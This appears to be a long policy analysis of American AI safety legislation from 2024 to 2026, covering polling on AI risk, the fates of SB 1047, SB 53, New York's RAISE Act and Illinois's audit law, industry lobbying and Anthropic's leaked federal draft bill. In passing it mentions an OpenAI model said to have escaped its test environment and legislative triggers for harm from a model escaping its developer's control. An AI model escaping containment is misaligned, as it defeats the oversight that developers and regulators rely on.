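Even a hard issue can divide people if they hear about it from different sources. More than 70% of Americans surveyed said they knew little about cryptocurrency when FTX, a large exchange, collapsed in 2022. Left-leaning outlets blamed weak regulation, while right-leaning ones stressed the dishonesty of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, a major Democratic donor, and their audiences came to blame different things. When researchers gave everyone the same article containing both explanations, Republicans became more supportive of regulation, while Democrats, most of whom already favored it, hardly changed their views.

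Culpepper and Lee looked for revealing cases, so their book is better evidence of what scandals can do than of what they usually do. Lee concedes that the effect across all corporate scandals might be small. Culpepper expects companies to gradually weaken the resulting rules, much as Coffee does.

### Warnings of extinction

Some critics of AI safety campaigns say that talk of human extinction distracts the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about catastrophe, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none.

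In the two experiments that used a five-point scale, headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points. Worry about present harms didn't fall consistently. In the experiment that included British participants, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. There was no such drop in the last and largest experiment, where people rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read.

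This is good evidence that worrying about one AI risk doesn't distract people from others. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, because people can worry more about everything at once, while a legislature has limited time for AI. A committee that spent its spring on extinction risk might neglect fake pornography even if voters cared about it as much as before.

### When politicians talk about AI

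Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested how voters react when a politician talks about AI. In late 2024 they ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some saw no statement, and the rest saw one of three statements on AI and automation by an invented politician. One promised growth and new jobs, another warned of job losses, and the third mixed the two.

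| Statement | Wants politicians to act | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3.0 points lower |
| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No clear change |

The statements also reduced polarisation. Participants tended to move away from their earlier beliefs, and those still willing to sign a petition were more likely to choose a balanced one after reading the optimistic or balanced statement. Left-wing and right-wing participants responded similarly. But the invented politician had no party, so this doesn't show what would happen if Democrats backed an AI bill and Republicans attacked it.

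Research on other subjects suggests that party labels might matter less than people fear. PoliSciData, which summarises political science papers, describes a study of 12,177 Americans that used two versions of 70 real news articles, one with the references to parties and one without. The references had mostly modest effects on opinion, smaller than those in experiments with invented party positions.

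The worry about crude demands has better support. All three statements that Battiston and colleagues used, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. People who had just heard about AI seemed to want somewhat more of everything. Only 24% knew that chatbots work by prediction, so few could have had a view on how to test one.

A well-funded campaign could also use publicity to reduce demand for rules. In an experiment with 2,142 participants, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) found that telling Americans about AI's environmental benefits lowered their support for regulation and raised their support for subsidies.

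### Republicans, Democrats and safety rules

Opinion on whether to regulate AI doesn't yet follow party lines closely. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed seven countries, found that ideology had no clear effect on support for regulation, while people who knew more about AI, or thought it riskier, were more supportive. In a 2026 American survey, two-thirds of adults thought the government had done too little to rein in AI, and ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports almost no gap between the parties.

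Specific proposals also draw support from both parties. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* and Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* report polls by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, so the choice of questions may have encouraged agreement. The University of Maryland used a more demanding method, asking people to consider arguments for and against a treaty banning autonomous weapons before they answered. Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters in May whether the United States should coordinate its AI rules with other countries.

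| Proposal | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | Tech.co |
| No building until AI is controllable | 84% | 83% | Tech.co |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | Tech.co |
| Formal government review before release | 76% | 64% | Miami Herald |
| Treaty against autonomous weapons | 77% | 75% | University of Maryland |
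| Coordination with other countries | About 60% | About 40% | Fox News |

The parties seem to agree more on what should happen than on who should be in charge of it. They differ most on working with foreign governments, and more on a government review than on mandatory tests, although a change of wording could explain that. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* is consistent with this, since the parties share the worry but differ on regulation and on whether to trust the United States or the EU to regulate AI. Support can also weaken over time, and support for the weapons treaty fell from 81% to 74% in about two years.

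Economic policy on AI may divide voters sooner than safety policy does. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes research in which voters' preferences for handling job losses, such as paying for retraining, followed their existing politics. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, in *Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Globalization*, also see a partisan divide emerging in the United States.

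Politicians may divide before voters do. *How new issues become polarized*, which combines a survey of American legislators with case studies, describes broad early support from both parties, when AI had no settled coalitions or party positions. That window narrowed as AI became tied to subjects the parties already fought over and as lobbying became better organised. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Schneier on Security, March 2026) argues that President Trump drew the partisan lines himself with his order against state AI laws.

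Voters' views of the companies have also begun to split by party. According to Axios (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026. Anthropic, which had quarrelled publicly with the Trump administration, had a gap of only one point.

### How much voters care, and about what

Battiston and colleagues found that in 2024 AI hardly featured in party platforms or parties' social media posts in Europe or the United States. When they questioned some of their participants again around the start of 2025, about 40% had read at least one article on AI or automation, and 25% had looked up a politician's position. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* found that few Americans ranked AI as a top issue, and that about as many trusted Republicans on it (25%) as trusted Democrats (23%).

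AI was still a low priority for voters in the November 2026 midterm elections. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for everything else. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026), written for the polling firm Gallup, lists the economy, health care and the Iran war as the top priorities. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites another poll in which living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

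Voters felt strongly about data centres. Exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) showed large majorities against building them nearby. EconoTimes reports a poll with 72% opposed, while the Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49% earlier in the year. Question wording could explain much of that difference.

*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers fear technology could make their job obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier. The Annenberg survey, which asked specifically about AI, found 41% worried, including 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans. That gap is wider than most partisan gaps on safety rules, so a campaign that led with jobs might attract more attention but also divide people more.

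Many people will agree that AI could be catastrophic if a pollster suggests it, but other harms matter more to them when they choose what to act on. In a 2025 survey described in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans agreed that AI would threaten the future of humanity. In a 2026 trial, the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms. Reading about environmental harms made people most willing to act, and reading about human extinction made them least willing.

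Campaigners have tried to connect these worries. That summer, the messaging firm Engagious played arguments to focus groups of conservatives and liberals (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The version that worked with both groups began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, and ended with catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to show how the public would react, but the order fits the other evidence.

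Voters drawn in this way may not care much about the contents of a safety law. Someone angry about a data centre's electricity use gains nothing from an audit that tests a model's knowledge of viruses. Leicht's prediction that the public would blame AI for lost jobs looks reasonable so far, though people are angry about data centres too. For now, a legislator could probably still negotiate audit requirements fairly quietly, but no longer has much chance of keeping AI as a whole out of politics.

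### From a survey answer to a law

These experiments measure opinions minutes after people read something, and the effects may not last. When Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 participants about two months later, those who had read the politician's statements no longer differed in their policy preferences from those who hadn't. Trump's election and the fall of the German government had happened in between, and either could have overwhelmed the effect of a single short text. Months of coverage might have a more durable effect, but researchers can't easily assign people to that.

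People also don't always do what they say they will in a survey. Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. Participants read what the researchers gave them, whereas people outside an experiment can ignore a story or hear it from an outlet that shares their politics, as many did with FTX.

None of these experiments included lawmakers. Earlier studies of Congress and the states found that policy matches majority opinion only about half the time, so a shift of a tenth of a point among voters might change nothing. It would matter most to a legislator who already expected a close election or a difficult vote. Even a brief rise in public interest could help pass a finished bill, as the days after the Goldman Sachs hearing suggest, but it would do much less for an agency that still had two years of detailed requirements to write.

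## What happened to AI safety bills that drew more or less attention

By December 2026, American state legislatures had sent governors four bills on the safety of frontier models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and the other three became law, one each in California, New York and Illinois. Legislators rewrote some of these bills during a public fight and others in talks that few people followed, which allows a comparison of how the texts changed.

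Researchers usually measure attention by counting news stories, but nobody seems to have published a count for these bills. The number of organisations that registered opposition is a cruder guide. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, reported 165 for SB 1047. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists nine for its successor, SB 53, four of which offered to drop their opposition in return for changes. These numbers reflect companies' alarm more than voters' interest. Most AI bills alarm few people. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) counted more than 1,500 in state legislatures that year, and Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) found that states had enacted more than 100 by July.

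### The public fight over SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, be able to shut a dangerous model down, and hire an outside auditor. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. If a model caused harm, the state could have fined its developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence, which was about $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest models covered.

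Much of the argument took place on social media and in open letters. Fortune (2024) described snarky memes and a clash between "doomers", who fear that AI could destroy humanity, and "accelerationists", who want companies to develop it as fast as possible. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, Nobel laureates and Hollywood actors supported the bill, while very rich technology companies fought it. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that the bill made prominent California Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, nervous about offending the industry.

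The publicity didn't make the text cruder. An early version would have made developers certify their safety measures under penalty of perjury, created a new state agency, and let the attorney general sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic asked for changes in a public letter in July. In August legislators removed the perjury clause, dropped the agency but kept a small board, and restricted lawsuits filed before any harm. They also responded to complaints about vague wording. For example, Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, cites critics who said the bill didn't make clear when an AI system had caused a disaster. The sponsors then excluded cases in which a model had only passed on information available elsewhere.

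The legislature passed the bill by about three to one. Amodei had written to Newsom in its favour, though he still found parts "concerning or ambiguous" (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024). Newsom vetoed the bill, writing that it covered only the largest models, ignored whether they were used in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security.

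The explanation in Newsom's veto message doesn't fit what he did next. SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same computing threshold as the vetoed bill and also spares companies with lower revenue from its heavier duties, so it concentrates even more on the largest developers. But it requires no auditor, doesn't ban the release of dangerous models, and has much smaller fines. Transformer's explanation, that Newsom gave way to industry pressure, seems more plausible. Newsom did have better advice by 2025, though, because he had appointed a group of experts after the veto.

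### What SB 53 lost in its final weeks

The experts' report of June 2025 favoured public disclosure of safety practices, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. SB 53 was a smaller bill at the time, but in July Senator Scott Wiener said in his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that he would add disclosure rules based on the report. The privacy committee approved the larger bill by 10 votes to none.

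SB 53 then went to the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, which decides in private, twice a year, which bills may go on to a full vote. The committee had about 260 other bills to consider that month. SB 53 came out weaker on 29 August, and legislators changed dozens more passages on 5 September. The Assembly passed it a week later by 57 votes to 7.

According to the privacy committee's analysis, legislators made several cuts to address opponents' concerns, including removing the independent audits that would have started in 2030. They lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, and the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. Instead of publishing risk assessments of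 models they use in-house, developers send confidential summaries to the state's emergency office.

These edits also explain the odd rule that a theft of model weights must be reported only if it results in death or injury. The July draft covered thefts that could lead to safety risks, and the September version added the requirement of death or injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that anyone with full control of stolen weights can train the safeguards out of a model. Under the final clause, the state might not learn of a theft until after it had caused harm that an earlier warning could have prevented.

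Some of the late changes were improvements. A disaster now counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, down from 100 in the earlier draft. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, had questioned the higher number at a public hearing. Legislators also clarified that a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. Trade associations wanted 60 days to correct a violation before any fine, but they didn't get it.

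The higher revenue threshold is harder to explain. The experts had warned against thresholds based on company size because small developers can build powerful models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. After the change, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations quoted that warning in a letter objecting to the bill's focus on large developers. None of the published arguments shows who wanted the higher threshold.

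Californians could read the new text a week before the vote but couldn't learn who had written it. The San Francisco Public Press tried to find out who had asked for each change. Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details, and his staff said they were unable to answer. A spokesman said that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had all taken part in the talks, that Anthropic had given technical help, and that Wiener had met TechNet, a trade group. When the Public Press requested records, a Senate committee released letters sent to other committees but none sent to Wiener's office, citing a legal exemption.

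### Which employees may report a danger

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or officer who reported a danger. The final law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. It does not protect contractors hired to test a model for dangerous abilities, even though they might be the first to find them.

The Public Press compared these rules with laws on aviation, cars, railways and health care, which protect far more people. It also concluded that SB 53 protects a whistleblower only after harm has occurred, unless the person has foreseen a catastrophe. That is a little too harsh, because the act also protects a covered employee who reasonably believes that the company has broken the act's disclosure rules, even if no one has been hurt. But it doesn't protect an employee who warns of a danger that could kill ten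 people and can't point to a broken rule.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds other gaps. A company that retaliates against a whistleblower faces a penalty of $10,000 per violation, 1% of the maximum penalty for other breaches of the act. The emergency office also has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour after a report.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team on this part because they worried about leaked trade secrets and bad publicity. He thought those worries deserved some weight. The advocates in the talks accepted a compromise that disappointed two allies that had supported an early draft, the Signals Network and Oakland Privacy. People who want quiet talks often assume that the advocates who take part will speak for the rest, but here they did not speak for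 all their allies.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the last cuts. In its letter to the committee, it said the requirements would formalise practices that it and many of its competitors already followed. Such a law changes little at first, but makes it harder for a company to abandon those practices when competition gets tougher.

### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill required developers that spent more than $100 million on training to publish a safety plan and take "appropriate" steps against unreasonable risks of disaster, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. IBM and Meta said it would burden small developers. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the State Assembly, replied that it would apply only to the very largest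 developers, according to PYMNTS.

Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide whether to sign the New York bill, and in New York a governor can sign a bill after the sponsors agree to amend it. By then California had enacted SB 53, which gave opponents of the New York bill a weaker text to point to. The trade association CCIA compared the two that October in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had already published *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), which makes a constitutional argument that such bills impose costs far beyond a state's borders.

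OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, lobbied Hochul to bring the bill into line with California's SB 53. Her draft amendment replaced the legislature's whole text with language taken almost word for word from SB 53, according to City & State New York reporting cited by the San Francisco Public Press. Bores and the Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, then won some of their provisions back. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and New York gets an office to oversee developers.

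The sponsors preserved the bill's reporting deadline, but the maximum fines fell to a tenth of what the legislature had approved, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the duty to take appropriate precautions was removed. The Public Press is therefore only partly right to credit the sponsors with preserving the bill's stronger provisions on accountability and liability.

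New York's bill got weaker as it drew more attention, because the industry campaigned against it and the governor settled the text in private. California's compromises also spread. Raising the revenue threshold in Sacramento in September effectively raised it in Albany three months later. Salib had correctly predicted in June that states would copy one another's safety laws and would probably not write incompatible ones. He meant this as reassurance, but copying can also carry a loophole from one state's hurried final week into the next state's law.

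### Audits in Illinois and evaluators in Massachusetts

Illinois's SB 315 uses the same scope and definitions as the other two laws and adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* suggests that the three states coordinated deliberately, with each adding requirements. The Illinois bill had broad support from both parties and probably drew less attention than SB 1047 or RAISE, so it is the best example of a quiet process that produced a stronger rule.

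Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in passing it. If so, the industry was divided, and Culpepper expects companies to lose their usual advantage in quiet politics when that happens. Anthropic may want strict rules on principle. It may also expect an audit to cost it less than its rivals would pay, because it already publishes much about its testing. By Amodei's account, then, the company helped pass a requirement that the industry had removed from California's bill.

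A federal law could still cancel the Illinois audits before they begin. Congress has been discussing proposals that would override state rules, including the bipartisan FRONTIER Act and a weaker draft circulated by Anthropic. Hashim (2026) criticises the Anthropic draft in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Illinois set the first audit about eighteen months after the bill was signed, which gave auditors time to prepare and opponents time to lobby Congress.

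Massachusetts legislators have also considered using outside evaluators. Anthropic says it pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in Massachusetts, Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana. None of those states had enacted a similar frontier law by June 2026, when CSIS finished its comparison.

| Bill | Coverage | Outside checking | Consequences of breach | Precision | Durability and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
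| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 (loud) | Models costing over $100 million to train | Outside auditor | Fines of up to 10%, then 30%, of computing costs | Clearer after amendments, with some broad terms | A state board could update the scope |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Developers with revenue above $100 million | Audits from 2030 | Up to $10 million | Covered risky thefts of weights | Attorney general could adjust the scope |
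| SB 53, signed in 2025 (quiet final stage) | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | None required | Up to $1 million | Thefts count only after death or injury | Yearly advice to the legislature |
| RAISE, passed in June 2025 | Developers spending over $100 million on training | Officials could read most redacted passages | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Broad terms such as "appropriate" | No scheduled review |
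| RAISE, signed in December 2025 | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Oversight office, no audits | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Mostly California's wording | Yearly reports from the office |
| Illinois SB 315, signed in 2026 (fairly quiet) | Much the same as California's | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | Civil penalties | Mostly shared definitions | A federal law could override it |
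| Massachusetts proposal | Frontier developers | Outside evaluators | None yet | Untested | Not enacted by June 2026 |

SB 1047 had the strongest provisions for checking and consequences, but it never took effect. As of December 2026, no developer has undergone an audit required by a state frontier AI law. CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed to gain traction, while modest ones that match what companies already do became law. Illinois's audit requirement is a partial exception.

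### A moratorium that people noticed

The clearest effect of attention was to stop a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which House Republicans put into the federal budget bill in May 2025. The bill passed the House by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known the clause was there and would have voted against the bill if she had. The moratorium was put into a huge budget bill much like the derivatives act of 2000 and Citigroup's repeal in 2014, both of which became law.

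This time the clause drew many opponents. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected. Amodei argued against it in a newspaper essay, and The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes him calling it "too blunt". Senator Ted Cruz, its main defender, tried to soften it to win over his colleagues. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee moved to remove it, and the Cato Institute quotes her as saying that it would let big technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

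The moratorium was less unpopular among senators than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove it after his compromise with Blackburn collapsed, and others presumably saw no reason to defend a provision that was going to fail. Senate rules also made it easier to remove, because senators can force votes on single clauses of a budget bill and still pass the rest. House members who disliked Citigroup's clause in 2014 could not reject it separately from the rest of the bill.

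Public attention kept the states free to act, and California enacted SB 53 three months later. But in December 2025 President Trump signed an order that told the attorney general to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from them. The order didn't need a vote in Congress, so senators couldn't vote it down.

### Amodei's account of SB 1047

In early December 2026, Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying reasonable things about safety laws but should now be judged on their actions. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's long reply drew nearly 1.9 million views, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026).

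Amodei thinks SB 1047 was too strong and that its supporters and opponents turned it into a tribal fight on social media. He thinks this helped form a lasting coalition against AI regulation. In 2024 he believed Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, because the big companies hated it far more than they hate most legislation. He says he therefore wrote several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with the sponsors, drafted most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and called the governor.

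Amodei runs a company that SB 1047 would have regulated, and a lighter law costs it less. The account also presents Anthropic's compromises as the realistic choice. But he held at least part of this view before anyone challenged him. Lawfare describes an essay in which he complained that sensationalist social media accounts had let some of the least sensible voices dominate earlier debates on AI.

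Whatever his motives, his account has a weakness. It implies that Amodei's qualified support should have improved SB 1047's chances, but Newsom vetoed the bill even after it had been softened with many of Anthropic's changes. Some of the companies that opposed SB 1047 later fought RAISE, which had no auditor or shutdown requirement by the time it passed, so a milder bill in 2024 might not have satisfied them either.

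The coalition may also have other origins. Leading the Future started in August 2025, almost a year after the veto, when the bills under debate were SB 53 and RAISE. Andreessen Horowitz had already helped to fund a similar campaign group for the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily in the 2024 elections. The fight over SB 1047 may have introduced some of the allies to one another, but even without it the firm had a reason to start such a group and a model for it.

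The bill's supporters give a different account. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author backed the bill, says opponents tried to present it as a fight between nanny-state Democrats and progress. The blogger was therefore especially pleased when Elon Musk endorsed the bill, since Musk is hard to describe as a nanny-state Democrat. On this account, supporters were trying to make the issue less tribal. Transformer says the bill had wide public support across the political spectrum and that industry pressure on one governor killed it. Salib thinks many of the critics' objections, such as vague terms and limited enforcement budgets, would apply to any law.

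Both accounts treat SB 1047 as an example of noisy politics, but it barely qualifies by Culpepper's definition. Founders, investors and researchers argued heatedly about it online, while AI hardly featured in the party politics of 2024. Broad support in a poll doesn't mean that voters were thinking about the bill. Newsom could expect most voters to forget a veto, while the industry would remember if he signed. That is closer to quiet politics, and it suggests that the bill's supporters may have had too little public attention, whereas Amodei thinks there was too much.

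Amodei's post revived the charge of regulatory capture, and critics asked why the head of a private company was designing laws. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of capture in 2025 over SB 53. According to The Decoder, Amodei answered that the act was written to affect only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. That is a fair answer to the claim that the act crushes start-ups, but it doesn't address whether companies above the threshold got a lighter law than they would have without Anthropic's help.

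### Money in the 2026 campaigns

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. It announced more than $100 million in funding, and Meta set up super PACs of its own. According to Built In, these groups aim to elect people who can block or reshape AI bills. On the other side, Public First supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress run it, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

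The industry wasn't losing in California when it started the super PAC Leading the Future, so the launch doesn't fit Schattschneider's expectation that the side losing in private will go public. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the year before, and within weeks of the launch legislators removed the audits from SB 53 and reduced its fines. The super PAC makes more sense as a threat to legislators who might sponsor the next bill. Its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress, and its affiliate's advertisements attacked him over his former employer's work for the immigration authorities. Because the campaign could frighten other sponsors without informing voters about AI rules, it made sponsoring an AI bill politically riskier but did not make AI more salient.

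This makes the election results poor evidence of what voters want from AI law, including whether they support audits. AI ranked well below the economy and health care in November's polls, and candidates with AI money behind them, like any others, could have won or lost for reasons outside any super PAC's control.

Wiener also ran for Congress, for the seat Pelosi was leaving, and reached the final stage against Connie Chan. In an October debate the two argued over the Public Press's reporting on AI, and Stoll (2026) complains in *Our AI Reporting Reached the Congressional Candidate Debates* that the facts got lost. SB 53 was more than a year old by then, so voters could hold Wiener to account for the bill but could no longer get the audits back into it.

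### What four bills can't settle

SB 1047 drew the most attention of the four bills and was the only one a governor vetoed. If exactly one bill had to fail and attention made no difference, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the bill with the most attention.

The bills also differed in other ways. SB 1047 would have made developers pay for harm their models caused, which the three laws don't do directly. It would probably have met resistance even if few people had heard of it, and its contents may have caused both the attention and the veto. Newsom, Hochul and the governor of Illinois, J. B. Pritzker, have different ambitions, and their states have different industries. In the two years between the California veto and the Illinois signature, models became much more capable and many developers voluntarily published safety plans, so a requirement that looked radical in 2024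 may have looked ordinary by 2026.

The earlier bills also shaped the later ones, so the four are not independent cases. Wiener wrote SB 53 knowing why SB 1047 had failed, Hochul worked from SB 53, and Illinois built on both. As the Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025, the controversy over SB 1047 pushed later bills from liability towards transparency. It may have made those quieter bills weaker by frightening their sponsors, as Amodei's account implies. SB 1047 may also have made them possible, because Newsom appointed his experts only after vetoing it.

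The drafts of a single bill are easier to compare, because the author, the governor and the subject stay the same. Both of Wiener's bills lost provisions in August or September, when California's legislature is always rushed, so some weakening would probably have happened with or without public attention. But the 2024 bill still required an auditor when it was vetoed, and Anthropic had published its requests, so anyone could check which ones legislators had granted. The 2025 bill lost its audit requirement within a few weeks, and more than a month after the vote Wiener misstated when its whistleblower protections applied.

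## What leaks, interviews and filings show about lobbying on AI rules

The San Francisco Public Press never found out who had asked for each late change to SB 53. Reporters and researchers sometimes learn what companies ask for in private through interviews with experts, laws that make officials publish their papers, and leaked drafts. Each route reveals a different part of lobbying. Leaked documents tend to be embarrassing ones, since few people would risk their job to leak something routine.

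### Interviews, spending reports and public comments

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences AI rules. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems officials work on. Thirteen described advocacy, which includes ordinary lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, nine mentioned control of information, seven mentioned companies' status, and seven mentioned the media. The experts mostly worried that this influence would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasised some goals.

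The counts show how many experts thought of each channel, which may differ from how often companies use it or how well it works. Agenda-setting also leaves few documents, because a company that convinces an official that audits are premature doesn't have to ask anyone to remove an audit requirement from a bill.

American lobbyists must file quarterly reports on their spending and the issues they worked on. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024, nearly seven times its total for 2023, according to MIT Technology Review. But the reports don't include the wording a lobbyist proposed or the names of the legislators who received it. A draft bill costs almost nothing to send, so a company's spending reveals little about what it asked for.

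Federal agencies publish most of the comments they receive on proposed rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than most other groups, although the researchers had expected that companies might overwhelm officials with technical material. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, compared with about nine in a civil society comment of the same length. Universities cited research articles roughly eight times as often as businesses did.

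Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited more laws and government documents than the businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies make the informal arguments while their associations make the legal ones. Groups of every type cited their own work, but 38 commenters, including ten businesses and 13 civil society organisations, accounted for more than half of these self-citations.

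Citations are an imperfect measure of information. A developer that describes how its unreleased model behaved in a test gives officials new information, but may have no published source to cite. The researchers also left out comments shorter than two pages and proposals that never led to an agency response. The remaining comments are public, so they show what companies are willing to write when rivals and reporters can read it.

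Public comments may also have little effect on rules. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. A company that doesn't get its way through comments can still get it in private meetings, which the financial industry dominated in the Volcker Rule talks.

### What Anthropic's draft bill would have done

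In June 2026 Anthropic published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which asked governments to take the legal power to block dangerous AI models. Some congressional offices then wanted to know how its ideas would look as a bill. Anthropic's staff wrote one and gave it to a small number of offices. Politico obtained the confidential text and published it on 16 October.

Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the Commerce Department could stop a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the model would also have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Before stopping a model, the department would have to convince a federal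 court.

Hashim adds that the court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the outside evaluators. It would have to consider how a stop would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

Outside evaluators would check developers' models, but the evaluators could certify themselves as qualified. Charlie Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

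Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office sets out the bill's main terms.

| Clause | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | The same |
| Stopping a model | The Commerce Department must first win in court | The department issues an order, which the developer can then challenge |
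| Other authorities | No other agency, state legislature or state court could suspend a model over catastrophic risk | No other federal official could do so over imminent catastrophic risk |
| Outside evaluators | Certify themselves | The largest developers must use a licensed evaluator |
| Raising standards later | The department can't set standards for evaluators or safe models | The department sets minimum requirements and reviews them yearly |
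| State laws | Overrides rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Much the same |
| Security and loss of containment | Stronger, according to Hashim | Weaker |

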